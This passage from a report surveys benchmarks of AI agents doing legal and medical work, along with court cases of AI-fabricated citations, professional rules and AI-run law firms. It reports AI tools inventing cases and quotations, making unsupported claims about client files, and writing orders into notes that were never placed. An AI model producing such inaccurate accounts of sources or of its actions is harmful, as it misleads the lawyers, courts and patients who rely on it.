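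Success depended heavily on the area of law. Averaged over the 13 models, agents fully answered 44.2% of questions on health law but only 14.9% on family law. They also did worse on questions that required reconciling several authorities or conflicting ones (20.4%, against 29.9% for other questions). Taking more turns didn't reliably help. Opus 4.8 took the fewest, about 12 per question, while Kimi K2.6 took nearly 100 and passed 15.5%. Without any tools to look up sources, Opus 4.8 passed only 8.7%. A chatbot answering legal questions with its search switched off will perform much closer to that level than to an agent with tools.

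Most of the agents' answers were also much longer than the attorneys' model answers, which average 536 words. Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote about 2,320 words, often explaining points nobody disputed, so its answers take longer to check.

Scale AI's *PRBench* (2025) tests legal reasoning but not legal research. It has more than 1,100 tasks in finance and law, graded against over 19,000 criteria, and *PLawBench* (2026) counts 500 of the tasks as law. Models tested on PRBench often reached their conclusions through incomplete or opaque reasoning. The benchmark grades written answers rather than work by agents that use tools, so it shows little about tasks that take several hours.

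### Finished documents

The Legal Agent Benchmark (LAB), which includes the acquisition memo above, is the test closest to the work a law firm gives a junior lawyer. Harvey, which sells AI software to law firms, created it and chose the tasks and grading criteria. Harvey's lawyers broke client matters into assignments, each ending in a finished document such as a memo, a marked-up contract or a court filing. The public set has 1,749 tasks. When it had 1,251, *Parthenon Law* (2026) counted a median of 57 criteria per task, ranging from 23 to 194.

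Harvey keeps another 120 tasks private so that models can't train on them. Grupen, Pereyra and Pereyra (2026), in *Initial Results on Legal Agent Benchmark*, published the first scores on a private set in May. Two outside companies have since run their own versions, described in Artificial Analysis' *Announcing Harvey LAB-AA* (2026), Vals AI's *HLAB-Vals-1.1* (2026) and Artificial Analysis' *Harvey LAB-AA v1.1 Benchmark*. These are the best results from each:

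| Date | Tester | Best system | Full completion | Partial score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| May 2026 | Harvey | Claude Opus 4.7 | 7.1% | – |
| July 2026 | Artificial Analysis, first version | Claude Fable 5 | 14.2% | 93.6% |
| November 2026 | Vals AI | Gemini 4 Argon | 27.1% | 96.3% |
| November 2026 | Artificial Analysis, version 1.1 | Astra for Law 6.2 | 20.8% | 94.4% |

The rows aren't strictly comparable because Harvey corrected the private tasks during the year, each company uses its own scaffold and marking models, and Artificial Analysis now fails any document with a seriously misleading unsupported claim. Even so, agents have clearly improved. In July, 13 of the 28 models that Artificial Analysis tested completed no tasks.

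Gemini 4 Argon took 29 minutes and cost $10.55 per task, which is fast and cheap by a law firm's standards. In Harvey's May runs, agents that checked a draft and then changed it completed 1.5 percentage points more tasks on average, while agents that never revisited their draft completed 1.2 points fewer. Those differences are large when the best model completes 7% of tasks. But better models may revise more, so the figures don't show how much a firm would gain by telling its agent to revise.

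### Why a memo that meets 90% of its criteria may be unusable

GPT-6 Astra's partial scores on the two corporate tests are almost the same: 88.9% on Mercor's law tasks and 90.6% in Artificial Analysis's version of LAB. Its full-completion scores are 73.4% and 8.6%. The number of criteria explains most of the difference. If an agent met each criterion independently, its chance of meeting all of them would be:

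- 4.6 criteria: 0.889^4.6 ≈ 58%
- 57 criteria: 0.906^57 ≈ 0.4%

The real scores are higher than calculated because missed criteria cluster in the harder tasks. But the calculation shows why long documents are hard to get completely right. With 57 independent criteria, an agent would have to meet 98.8% of them on average to get the whole document right half the time, and 99.8% to get it right nine times in ten.

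Suppose that the acquisition memo meets 51 of its 57 criteria. The other six might all concern one contract, which lets the company's largest customer leave after the sale. The buyer would then overpay, because the price assumed that the customer would stay. The partner reading the memo sees careful work on seven contracts and nothing to suggest a problem with the eighth. To be sure that the memo is right, somebody has to read the contracts again, which is most of the work of preparing it.

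Missed criteria are often important ones. In the results from Drozdov and colleagues, 100 typical answers divide roughly like this:

- 27 pass
- 30 get an essential point wrong or leave it out
- 39 miss only less important criteria, such as a specific statute
- 4 meet every criterion but have a citation that doesn't check out

Full completion is still a stricter standard than a partner would apply. LAB's criteria include structural requirements as well as legal conclusions, so a document can fail for a fault that a partner would fix in a minute. Marking errors also add up across criteria. Mercor's original marking model wrongly failed 1.9% of the criteria that experts considered met. A marker that made independent errors at that rate on 57 criteria would pass a flawless memo only a third of the time. LAB uses other marking models, and their errors probably cluster on a few ambiguous criteria,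 so the real effect should be smaller. Harvey also removed 17 criteria that no agent could have met. If each had been in a different task, 14% of the private tasks would have been impossible to complete.

A 27% score therefore probably understates how often an agent produces a usable first draft. The 96% partial score isn't necessarily a better guide, because it doesn't show which drafts have a serious gap.

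### Does the same agent succeed every time?

Vidgen and colleagues ran every agent eight times on each task, but published the repeated-run results only as combined figures for law, banking and consulting. Gemini 3 Flash completed 24.0% of tasks in a single run, 36.7% in at least one of eight runs, and 13.4% in all eight.

In version 1.1, with four runs per task, GPT-6 Astra was the most consistent of the top models, passing 56.3% of tasks on all four runs. No model passed more than 68.6% of tasks in a single run, so at least four fifths of Astra's successes were on tasks it passed every time. If it had instead had a 68.6% chance of passing each task on each run, it would have passed all four runs on only 22% of tasks.

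Some of the inconsistency came from whether the agent looked for the information it needed. In version 1.1, the information needed to choose the right answer is often in an email or an earlier document, as it would be in an office. Bennett and colleagues found that agents sometimes searched for it in one run and not in another, although they had been told where it might be. Gemini 3.8 Flash searched the messages in 93% of runs. GPT-5.6 Sol and Kimi K3 did so in only about 15%, although their results improved considerably when they did.

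Drozdov and colleagues ran each model once per question, so their scores don't show whether an agent that answers a research question correctly would do so again.

### False citations

In a study first released in 2024, researchers at Stanford tested commercial legal research tools that search a database before answering. The tools hallucinated on 17% to 33% of queries, according to Drozdov and colleagues. The Stanford team counted an answer as a hallucination if it was wrong or cited a source that didn't support it, so most of the hallucinations were not invented cases. General chatbots invented authorities far more often.

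Legal Research Bench provides a newer but narrower measure. About 31.5% of answers met every criterion, but roughly one in seven of those (4.3% of all answers) failed the check on sources, leaving 27.2% that passed both. Some of these failures may have been harmless, since a broken link to a real case fails the check. Other answers cited nothing, such as Kimi K2.6's answer to the trailer question, which met every criterion. Opus 4.8 also failed that question because it missed one criterion, though it cited eight valid authorities. The 4.3% excludes false citations in answers that failed for other reasons, so the overall rate of false citations could be higher.

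A firm can mechanically check that the citations in every document exist, but it takes a lawyer to check that each case supports the argument. Chanda and colleagues' experiment with dermatologists suggests that a plausible source makes a wrong answer harder to reject.

In its current version of LAB, Artificial Analysis checks documents against the client's files for claims that the files don't support. It calls such a claim material if it would mislead a reader on a substantive point. The rates differ enormously between models:

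| Model | Partial score | Material unsupported claims per task | Full completion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Astra for Law 6.2 | 94.4% | 0.03 | 20.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra, highest setting | 93.8% | 0.06 | 15.0% |
| Muse Wonder Full | 95.5% | 0.62 | 13.1% |
| Muse Spark 1.3 | 96.0% | 1.68 | 8.9% |

Over 120 tasks, these rates amount to about four misleading claims by Astra for Law and about 200 by Muse Spark 1.3. Yet Muse Spark 1.3 has the highest partial score of the 15 systems at the top of the leaderboard, so a firm that chose its agent by partial score would have picked the one most likely to mislead it. Muse Spark 1.3 can score this high because most criteria check for required content, and few check for false claims. Vals AI's version of LAB doesn't check for false claims, which may partly explain why Muse Wonder Full scores 23.3% there and 13.1% with Artificial Analysis.

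These figures measure whether agents are faithful to the client's documents. They provide little evidence about whether agents invent case law, which was the problem in the court filings that Liu and colleagues collected.

### How well do lawyers do on the same work?

Vals AI has compared AI tools with lawyers twice, first in a February 2025 report that used more than 500 samples of work from law firms. The lawyers came from Cognia Law, an outsourced legal services company, according to Law360's *Harvey Leads In Benchmarking Study Against Human Lawyers*. The task closest to an agent's work required several steps of research to answer questions using company filings in EDGAR, the US securities regulator's database. The lawyers scored 70.1%, according to Artificial Lawyer's *Vals Publishes Results of First Legal AI Benchmark Study* (2025). The only AI product that attempted the task, Vecflow's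 Oliver, scored 55.2%.

The second report, from October 2025, used 200 questions about US law. LawNext's *Vals AI's Latest Benchmark Finds Legal and General AI Now Outperform Lawyers* (2025) reports that all four AI products, including the general-purpose ChatGPT, beat the lawyers and scored within four points of one another. The lawyers came from a US firm and worked without generative AI.

Vendors could choose whether to appear in the reports, which probably makes AI tools as a group look better than they are. According to Artificial Lawyer's *Vals Legal AI Research Eval* (2025), key companies stayed out of the October report, and at least one major vendor took part but kept its results private. LexisNexis, one of the largest legal publishers, withdrew from the February report, citing timing.

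The tools can beat lawyers on these scores without getting whole answers right. But lawyers also lose many marks on multi-step research, as the 70.1% shows, and the audit of Los Angeles debt judgments found errors in routine legal work too. Lawyers also disagree about what counts as a correct answer. When Drozdov and colleagues had three attorneys mark the same 45 answers, the attorneys agreed on whether a whole answer passed only 87.9% of the time, although the questions were meant to have objective answers. The marking model agreed with the majority of the attorneys almost as often.

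The most useful missing figure is how often a lawyer working alone meets every criterion. Neither Drozdov and colleagues nor Vidgen and colleagues report it, although Vidgen and colleagues had professionals redo 96 of their tasks to check the timing and the marking. The rate might be low. A lawyer with a 97% chance of meeting each of a LAB memo's 57 criteria, independently of the others, would meet them all on only 18% of such memos, which is below Gemini 4 Argon's score. Law firms manage despite such errors because a second lawyer reviews the work, and a client rarely sees a first draft.

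### Lawyers working with AI

All of these tests measure agents working alone. In *AI-Powered Lawyering* (2025), Daniel Schwarcz and co-authors ran a randomized trial in which upper-level law students did six legal tasks with Vincent AI (a legal research tool that draws on a database of sources), OpenAI's reasoning model o1-preview, or no AI.

Vincent AI and o1-preview both improved the quality of the students' work. Productivity rose significantly in five of the six tasks, by 38% to 115% with Vincent AI and by 34% to 140% with o1-preview. Students using o1-preview produced deeper analysis but also some invented material. Students using Vincent AI produced about as much invented material as those without AI.

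The students' time included reading and correcting what the AI wrote, so the gains are what remained after checking. That makes them more relevant to a law firm than an agent's speed on LAB. But students may gain more from help than experienced lawyers do, and both tools answered requests one at a time. The trial didn't test an agent that works for half an hour and hands over a finished memo. Errors in such a memo may be harder to see because the person checking it hasn't followed the research.

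### A time horizon for legal work

Harvey, Mercor and Vals AI report success rates for legal tasks, not time horizons. Calculating a horizon properly would require timing lawyers on tasks of many lengths and running agents on all of them. Mercor's tasks come closest to allowing this. The professionals who wrote its law tasks estimated an average of 2.4 hours each. When colleagues redid a sample from all three professions, they averaged 1.37 hours against the writers' estimate of 1.70. If the law estimates were too high by the same proportion, the true average for law may be about 1.9 hours.

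The rough method from the section on computer use gives GPT-6 Astra a 50% horizon of 6 to 8 hours on Mercor's tasks. It gives Gemini 3 Flash, which scored 25.9% in January, a horizon of 35 to 43 minutes. This tenfold rise in nine months is faster than METR's trend in software, but the changes to Mercor's test probably account for part of it.

By the same method, GPT-6 Astra's horizon on LAB is about a fifteenth of the length of the average assignment, or 40 minutes if that assignment takes a lawyer ten hours. The model's legal horizon is therefore a working day on one test and well under an hour on the other, while METR estimates its software horizon at about a working week. The two legal figures differ because of the number of criteria and how strictly the tests mark, as well as what the agent can do.

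The method also assumes that success falls with task length as steeply as it does in software, but MIT FutureTech's results for written work cast doubt on this. In Legal Research Bench, agents failed more often when an answer had to meet more criteria. Averaged over all models, they passed 41.8% of questions with six or fewer criteria and 15.2% of those with thirteen or more. A lawyer deciding what to give an agent may therefore learn more from counting the points that have to be right than from estimating how many hours the job would take.

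## What do courts, professional rules and insurers require of lawyers who use agents?

Courts and professional bodies treat an agent's work as the work of the lawyer who uses it, so the lawyer must check it and answer for any error that gets through. However reliable the agent becomes, lawyers must check the cases and statutes cited in a court document just as thoroughly. The regulator of solicitors in England and Wales has authorised two firms that deliver their services through AI, under rules that keep human solicitors responsible. Insurers publish little about their terms.

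### Why the lawyer stays responsible

The American Bar Association (ABA), the largest organisation of US lawyers, writes model rules of conduct that the states have adopted in various forms. ABA Formal Opinion 512, issued in July 2024, explains how those rules apply to generative AI. The opinion is advisory and created no new duties. The duty of competence means understanding what a tool can and can't do, and verifying its output as far as the tool and the task require. The duty of supervision means that partners set policies on AI and make sure junior lawyers and other staff follow them. The duty of candour forbids lawyers to make false statements of law or fact to a court, and requires them to correct any they have made.

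Courts and regulators have since turned these general duties into specific steps. One US state changed its court rules in 2026 to require filings to include verification that the legal authorities in them "exist and are accurately cited", according to UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026). In England, a tax tribunal in *Elden v Revenue and Customs Commissioners* (2026) ordered a party to attach the full judgment of every case it relied on and to certify that somebody had checked each reference. Mondaq's *AI In The Courtroom* suggests that other courts may copy this order.

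The Law Society, which represents solicitors in England and Wales, repeated in October 2026 that they remain accountable when they use AI (Law360, *Lawyers Can't Shift Blame For AI Errors, Law Society Warns*). Some newer proposals are harder to apply, such as safeguards for AI that "influences" a witness's evidence. Lawyers told Law360 that these might cover even routine preparation and research (*Lawyers Left Guessing On AI Influence In Witness Statements*).

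### A check that doesn't shrink

Suppose a brief cites 30 cases, and a lawyer needs six minutes to open each one and read the relevant passage. Checking the brief takes three hours. If the agent gets 5% of its citations wrong, the lawyer finds an average of one error for every two hours of checking. If the agent gets only 0.1% wrong, the check still takes three hours, but the lawyer finds an average of one error for every 100 hours, or about 33 briefs.

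Under the cost rule from the section on reliability, a lawyer should stop checking an agent's briefs once errors become rare enough. If finding one false citation takes 100 hours at $300 an hour, it costs $30,000, so checking saves money only if an uncaught false citation costs the lawyer more than that on average. The duty of candour requires the lawyer to check anyway, because a false citation also harms the judge and the other side. Fines have mostly been far below $30,000, so the main deterrent to filing unchecked briefs has to be the threat to a lawyer's licence and reputation.

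The duty to check AI output is more flexible outside the courtroom. Under Opinion 512, for example, a lawyer who uses AI to summarise many long contracts doesn't necessarily have to read every one if they have tested the tool on a smaller set and found its summaries accurate. Better agents can therefore reduce checking for this kind of work, but a few dozen summaries without an error would be weak evidence that a tool is reliable, as the section on reliability explained.

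### From Mata v. Avianca to Cork v Smith

The first widely known failure came in a personal injury claim against the airline Avianca. *AI Hallucination Cases*, a public database of court decisions kept by the French lawyer and data scientist Damien Charlotin, records that two New York lawyers used ChatGPT for research and cited at least six decisions that didn't exist. When the court asked about the decisions, the lawyers submitted copies that ChatGPT had also written. In June 2023 the judge fined them and their firm $5,000, partly because they had stood by the false cases.

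The leading English case is *Ayinde v Haringey*, one of two joined cases in the High Court (*Ayinde -v- London Borough of Haringey, and Al-Haroun -v- Qatar National Bank*, 2025). In *Ayinde*, a law centre challenged a London council's decision, relying on a barrister's written argument that cited five fake cases (Legal IT Insider, *UK High Court issues guidance on baseline expectations for practitioners using GenAI*, 2025). In the other case, a solicitor relied on legal research that his own client had done with AI. The court referred the lawyers to their regulators but didn't start contempt proceedings. It also told law firm partners and heads of chambers (the offices that barristers share) to take "practical and effective measures". According to New Law Journal's *Hazards of gen AI & fictitious cases* (2025), the court will ask in future cases whether they have done so.

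In *Cork v Smith*, decided in May 2026, the large international firm Pinsent Masons had asked the court for a routine order moving an insolvency practitioner's cases to a replacement. The draft order also released him from liability, and the judge asked what power the court had to do that for liquidations. The firm replied by quoting a rule, and the quoted wording gave exactly this power. In *Anthony Malcolm Cork & Anor v Mark Smith*, Judge Mullen (2026) writes that he looked up the rule on the government's legislation website and found that it said something quite different. The quoted words appeared nowhere in the insolvency rules. The firm then wrote that they were a "summary conclusion", an explanation the judge found impossible to accept.

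A junior lawyer had done the research in a 59-page conversation with an AI tool, whose answers contained made-up material almost from the start. Clarkslegal's *Litigation and Artificial Intelligence* says that the firm was piloting the tool. The answers included repeated warnings to verify them, but the lawyer never opened an authoritative source and didn't tell colleagues about using AI. According to Mondaq's *A Message To (Young) Lawyers*, the senior associate who signed the letters believed that no such power existed but assumed the junior had found something she had missed. A partner approved the first letter, and AI also helped to write the second. The judge criticised the lawyers publicly but didn't refer them to the regulator, to which the firm had already reported itself.

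The associate abandoned a correct belief when she saw a precise quotation, much as some dermatologists did in Chanda and colleagues' experiment. Two senior people saw the letter, but neither spent the few minutes needed to read the rule. Nobody opposed the application, so no other lawyer had a reason to check the rule. Judges handle such applications among their daily paperwork, with no time set aside for them, and this judge checked only because the rule surprised him.

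Asking the AI to correct itself isn't an adequate check. *Courts cracking down on error-strewn AI-assisted legal briefs* (The Straits Times, 2026) describes a Louisiana case in which a law clerk found fabricated quotations in a lawyer's draft. The lawyer asked Claude to fix them and filed the result without reading it. The judge found seven false or misrepresented quotations, fined the lawyer $1,000 and sent him on a three-hour course. Penalties can be much heavier. Rose (2026) reports in *Lawyer struck off for using fake AI-generated cases before SDT* that in September an English tribunal struck off a registered foreign lawyer who had used misleading AI-generated citations to defend himself against disciplinary charges.

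Judges have also issued orders that cite nonexistent cases. In a California dispute over a dog, one lawyer cited two invented cases, the opposing firm copied them into a draft order, and the judge signed it, according to the Los Angeles Times' *How a custody fight over an old dog showed why lawyers should* (2026). In October a US appeal court removed a Mississippi federal judge from a case after his order cited a nonexistent decision and relied on statements by fictitious people. Dechert's *AI Hallucinations Take Center Stage* (2026) reports that the judge blamed a law clerk's use of AI and called the errors clerical.

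### What the counts can show

Charlotin includes a case only if a court found or implied that a party had relied on invented material, apart from a few in which AI use was only alleged. The total nearly doubled between March and October 2026:

| Date in 2026 | Cases worldwide | Of which US |
|---|---|---|
| 27 March | 1,174 | about 750 |
| 17 May | 1,455 | – |
| June | 1,600 | 1,116 |
| 10 October | 2,184 | 1,492 |

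The October count comes from Vaquill (2026), a legal software vendor that consulted the database. Charlotin added about five and a half cases a day between the first two dates and five a day from May to October, so the pace has been fairly steady since the spring, though still much faster than last year's. Legal Reader's *AI “Hallucinations” Are Now Showing Up in Court Filings Faster Than Courts* (2026) counts 574 US cases in the first half of 2026, against 526 in all of 2025.

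These counts can't show whether lawyers or their tools are becoming more or less reliable, because nobody knows how many filings people prepare with AI. If there were 100,000 such filings in the US in 2025 and 300,000 in the first half of 2026, the share with a recorded false citation fell from 0.53% to 0.19%. If there were only 50,000 in the first half of 2026, it rose to 1.1%. The counts also leave out false citations that nobody noticed. Eugene Volokh, a law professor at UCLA, told the Los Angeles Times that there may be thousands of these.

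The total also depends on which cases are counted. Charlotin had 59 British cases in June. By October, the barrister Matthew Lee's *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker* (2026) had 100 entries, including suspected and disputed ones. The Bureau of Investigative Journalism searched published judgments from England and Wales and found at least 25 affected cases in 2026, according to Bot Mutiny's *Bureau Trawl Shared With Guardian Finds at Least 25 England and Wales* (2026). One was a $21 million dispute between two Nigerian oil companies, in which a barrister relied on an invented ruling.

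People without lawyers account for 60% of the US cases in Legal Reader's article and 64% of Lee's entries. Lee warns that such figures don't show which group makes more errors, because nobody knows how often each group uses AI. Mondaq's *Bad Lawyering, Or The Tech's Fault?* reports that by early June the database included nearly 600 cases involving lawyers, more than 460 of which had led to professional sanctions. Sullivan & Cromwell, a leading New York firm, had apologised to a judge after opposing lawyers found errors in its filing, including AI fabrications.

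One analysis classified 3,609 errors, of which 53% were invented cases, 20% were false quotations and 26% were misdescriptions of real cases. Software could flag most of the invented cases and false quotations, but not the misdescriptions.

The record is a better guide to the risks of chatbots than of agents, because most of the people caught were using mainstream chatbots, particularly ChatGPT. An agent that searches a database of opinions should invent fewer cases, but it can still miss the precedent that decides the matter. Charlotin's database wouldn't include a missed precedent, because that isn't a hallucination, or an error in a contract or private memo that no court sees.

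### What insurers have done

Malpractice insurance pays when a lawyer's mistake costs a client money, but policies commonly exclude fines, so lawyers tend to pay those themselves. Gatehouse Chambers (2026), a group of London barristers, predicted that *Cork v Smith* would lead to a new kind of negligence claim. The client in that case did nothing wrong but had to hire new solicitors, and waited more than seven weeks for an order that judges usually make without a hearing.

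Some insurers have begun to exclude all AI-related claims. In 2025 the American insurer W. R. Berkley drafted an exclusion for any claim arising from the use of AI, to be used in several kinds of liability policy, including cover for professional errors. Insurers rarely publish the terms they offer law firms, so it is unclear how many lawyers' policies contain such a clause. If a firm with this exclusion delegated work to agents, it would bear the whole loss from an uncaught error, and by the cost rule it would need a much better agent or a much better check.

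### How many lawyers use AI?

Surveys disagree widely on how many lawyers use AI. The ABA's 2024 technology survey found that 30% of respondents used AI tools, up from 11% a year earlier. In the same year, Clio, which sells software to law firms, put the figure at 79% of legal professionals, up from 19%. The ABA's figure is probably the better guide to lawyers in 2024. Unlike the ABA, Clio has a commercial interest in showing that AI is normal, and "legal professionals" is a wider group than lawyers. Both figures are too old to describe current use.

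Neither survey measured how many lawyers let an agent finish a job with many steps. Charlotin describes the main uses as research, finding precedents and sometimes drafting text, which people can do by asking one question at a time. The small share of agents' actions that Anthropic attributes to law also suggests that delegating whole tasks was still uncommon in early 2026, though that figure covers only one company's customers.

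Large law firms are spending heavily on AI. Kirkland & Ellis has set aside $500 million to build its own AI tools, and Freshfields has signed a deal with Anthropic, according to Legal Cheek's *AI law firm wins court case in UK first* (2026). This spending shows that firms expect AI to be useful, but their lawyers may still read everything the tools produce.

### Garfield AI

Garfield AI, a law firm that helps businesses recover unpaid debts of up to £10,000, was the first to get approval from the Solicitors Regulation Authority (SRA) for a service delivered through AI. When a user uploads an unpaid invoice, Garfield checks whether the claim is within the legal time limit and whether the debtor is solvent, then drafts a reminder for £2 or a formal letter before action for £7.50. If the debtor doesn't pay, Garfield can prepare the court claim and the documents for trial. Legal Futures' *SRA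 authorises first AI-only law firm* reports that the SRA examined the firm for eight months before authorising it in spring 2025.

The SRA made Garfield safer mainly by limiting what it can do. The SRA's statement says Garfield can't propose case law, which removes the main kind of error in Charlotin's database. It takes no step without the client's approval. Named solicitors are responsible for everything the system produces, and the firm must carry the same minimum insurance as any other. The SRA also required closer oversight in the early months. The co-founder Philip Young, a litigator, planned to check every live claim at first, then only samples once he was confident.

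Garfield is controlled by a conventional program with fixed rules, which uses language models for parts of the work. In April, Thomas (2026) reported in *Future of law* that a lawyer still checked every document a language model had written. Young added that the lawyers rarely changed anything, and that the human check might soon be more of a risk than a benefit. He is well placed to know how often they make changes, but he sells the service and hasn't published error rates. Few corrections could mean that the documents are good, or that the lawyers have stopped checking them closely.

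By June 2026 the firm had handled more than 600 claims and recovered about £500,000, or roughly £800 per claim. These are the firm's own figures, and they don't show how many claims failed or how many debtors would have paid after an ordinary letter.

Garfield won its first trial in May 2026. A freelance consultant paid about £400 in fees and recovered £7,000 from a hospitality business, which had hired a solicitor and a barrister and brought a counterclaim. Computer Weekly's *Artificial intelligence-based law firm wins in court* (2026) credits the AI with all the legal work before the trial, but a human barrister argued the case. One win is weak evidence about the quality of Garfield's work but better evidence about its cost, because small businesses usually write off such debts otherwise.

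In February 2026 the SRA authorised a second such firm, LawFairy, which handles immigration. It applies fixed rules where eligibility depends on objective criteria, and refers questions of judgment, such as whether an applicant is credible, to a person. Thomas reports that no other country has yet authorised AI-based firms in this way.

### Confidentiality, hourly billing and clients

Even a perfectly reliable agent would raise confidentiality problems. An agent looking for one clause may need to read a client's whole file, far more than a chatbot needs to answer a single question. Under Opinion 512, a lawyer needs the client's informed consent before putting the client's information into a tool that may learn from it, and a standard clause in the engagement letter isn't enough. The law firm Slaughter and May describes an English tribunal decision, *Munir*, that treats uploading confidential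 papers to open AI tools as a data protection matter. Large firms can solve much of this problem by building private tools or negotiating contracts with AI companies, but small firms have less bargaining power.

Billing by the hour gives firms less reason to save time. Opinion 512 allows a lawyer to charge for the time spent instructing an AI tool and reviewing the result, but not for the hours saved. A memo that takes ten hours at £300 an hour brings in £3,000. If a lawyer instead spends 15 minutes instructing an agent and reviews its draft in 27% of the original time, the share in OpenAI's GDPval study, the bill falls to £885. The firm loses £2,115 unless it fills the time with other work. A firm that charges a fixed fee keeps the saving, as Garfield does when it automates a £7.50 letter.

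Clients push the other way because they want cheaper memos. This pressure probably affects how firms and clients divide the saving more than whether lawyers use agents, since a firm that refuses to use them risks losing the work to one that does. Reliability limits agents' ability to finish legal work alone more than fees or confidentiality do, because a firm can negotiate its fees and buy a private system but can't contract out of its duty to the court.

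Pranav Srivastava, an Indian lawyer whom Thomas interviewed, expects clients to use AI tools directly for some predictable, cost-sensitive work instead of going to a law firm. The professional duty to check doesn't apply to those clients, and people without lawyers already account for most of the recorded cases of false citations.

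## How well do AI agents do whole medical tasks?

In a May 2026 test, the best AI agent fully completed 46% of a set of tasks that doctors do in patient records, but only 28% in all three of its runs. Among AI systems that answer clinical questions without working in the record, the best gave advice that could seriously harm the patient in about 3% of cases and the worst in about 25%, mostly by leaving something out. In Kenyan clinics, clinicians recorded better diagnoses and treatment plans when an AI system checked their notes, but a randomized trial with nearly 10,000 patients did not show that the patients did better.

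### Three kinds of medical work

Suppose a man with diabetes has high blood sugar and failing kidneys. An AI system could do three kinds of work for him:

- Answering a clinical question: his doctor asks which drug to add, and the system writes a reply.
- Acting in the patient record: an agent looks up his kidney results, orders the drug, writes a note and refers him to a kidney specialist.
- Managing a patient over time: for the next year, an agent follows his results, lowers the dose if his blood sugar falls too far, and stops the drug if his kidneys get worse.

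An order that an AI agent enters in a patient's record can go straight to the pharmacy, while an answer has no effect until somebody acts on it. Managing a patient is even harder, because each decision changes the situation for the next one. According to *CliniCARE-Bench* (2026), tests of AI systems that use patient records began with questions a database could answer and only later moved on to long clinical workflows.

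### The average answer and the worst one

HealthBench, which OpenAI released in 2025, tests the answers AI models give in 5,000 health conversations. OpenAI developed it with help from 262 physicians from 60 countries. Physicians wrote the marking criteria, each of which adds or subtracts points (*OpenAIs HealthBench in Action*, 2025). An answer might gain points for advising a patient to go to hospital and lose them for getting a fact wrong.

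HealthBench also has a worst-of-k measure, which counts only the lowest score among k answers to the same question. If a model answers a question about chest pain four times and scores 80, 75, 70 and 15, its average is 60, but its worst-of-four score is 15. For answers that can only pass or fail, worst-of-k is the same as pass^k, the chance of passing all k times.

The survey *Reasoning LLMs in the Medical Domain* (2025) reports that leading models doubled their average scores within a year but scored a third lower in the worst case. They were still unreliable at handling emergencies and asking for missing information. The average score reflects the answer a typical patient gets, but a service that answers the same question for thousands of people will give some of them its worst answer.

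### Harm by leaving things out

*First, do NOHARM* (Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues, 2025) measured how often AI advice could harm patients. It used 100 real questions that general doctors had sent to specialists at Stanford, covering ten specialties. Panels of three physicians rated how much harm would result from taking or omitting each of 4,249 possible actions. For example, a urine test, a standard antibiotic and advice on when to come back are appropriate for a simple urinary infection, but opioids and a trip to the emergency room are not.

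One study tested 20 language models and four clinical tools that search the medical literature before answering. Depending on the system, 2.9% to 24.6% of replies contained an error that could cause severe harm. The clinical tools had the lowest error rates. More than 80% of the severe errors were omissions, such as a missing test. Every model did worse when the researchers changed case details that should have made no difference.

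Wu and colleagues included a baseline that recommends nothing, which risked severe harm in 37% of cases. The worst system removed only about a third of that risk, while the best removed over nine tenths. Even the worst system might help a patient who would otherwise wait months for a specialist, but only if its reply doesn't lead the patient to stop waiting.

These rates assume that someone follows the advice as if it were complete. The automatic marker often counted an action as missing when the reply implied it but didn't state it. Many omissions concerned counselling and follow-up, which a competent doctor might arrange without a reminder. But the researchers supplied the relevant facts of each case, which a doctor has to find in the record.

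*IatroBench* (2026) also found more harm from omissions than from bad advice in all six models it tested. On its harm scale, GPT-5.2 scored 1.13 for omissions and 0.09 for harmful recommendations. Claude Opus had the lowest omission score, 0.79, but it was also the judge, so the model ranking is less trustworthy than the overall pattern. Results for patients' own questions are similar to NOHARM's. *No-Harm-Jury* (2026) cites a study by Draelos and colleagues in which four older models gave unsafe answers to between 5% and 13% of 222 questions.

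### Orders and notes in a simulated record

*MedAgentBench* (2025) was an early test of agents that work inside a patient record system. Licensed clinicians wrote 300 tasks in ten categories, and agents did them in a simulated system with the records of 100 patients. Most tasks take a single step, such as looking up one lab result or placing one order. *MedAgentBench* tested 12 models, including Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o, and concluded that agents were promising but not yet highly reliable.

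The second version gave agents a calculator and a memory that adds an instruction after each failure, according to *Medmarks* (2026). With about 30 tasks per category, an agent that gets one potassium order wrong can use the correction on the next. The score therefore shows how well an agent does after someone has corrected it on similar work. That is a fair test for a hospital that plans to supervise an agent closely at first, but not for one that wants to run it unsupervised from the start.

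*PhysicianBench* (Liu, Mohiuddin and colleagues, 2026) has longer tasks, based on 100 real consultations. In each one, the agent has to search a patient's history, reach a judgment, place orders or referrals, and write a note. The tasks cover 21 specialties and take an average of 27 tool calls. Agents connect directly to the record instead of operating a screen. The test has 670 checks, or nearly seven per task, and an agent completes a task only if it passes all the checks for that task.

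| Model | Completed in one run | Completed in all three runs |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 46.3% | 28.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 31.7% | 18.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 29.3% | 18.0% |
| GPT-5.4 | 27.7% | 13.0% |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | 18.7% | 6.0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 6.0% | 3.0% |

As on the software and legal tests, the agent is dependable on some tasks and inconsistent on others. About three fifths of GPT-5.5's successes came from tasks it passed in all three runs. The rest came from tasks it failed at least once, which makes those tasks hard to delegate.

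The agents rarely reached a wrong conclusion. More often they identified the right problem but left out a dose, a plan for monitoring the patient or a safety warning. In another common failure, the agent wrote the correct action in its note but never created the order. This is dangerous because a doctor who reads the note will assume the order was placed. It should also be among the easiest failures to catch, since software can compare the orders in a note with those in the system.

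GPT-5.5 made about 42 tool calls per task, compared with 25 for Opus 4.6, and Liu and colleagues think this deeper search helped it stick to the facts in the record. In one case, Opus 4.6 wrote that a patient wasn't taking a type of stomach-acid drug that the record listed. But searching more isn't enough, because Kimi K2.6 also made 42 calls per task and completed only 17% of tasks.

These scores date from the spring of 2026, and newer models probably do better. On OSWorld 2.0, the desktop test, the best full-completion scores have more than doubled since GPT-5.5. Agents will also have more training material. *MedUIGym* (2026), published in November, combines 150,505 record tasks from 17 sources for agents that work through the screen, with up to 1,000 training tasks from each of eight sources.

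### Following a patient for months

Tests of how well agents manage a patient over time mostly use past patients' records. *CliniCARE-Bench* describes LongMedBench, in which agents must find facts, put events in order and make decisions across repeated hospital admissions. In *ClinEnv* (2026), agents work through a patient's record in several stages.

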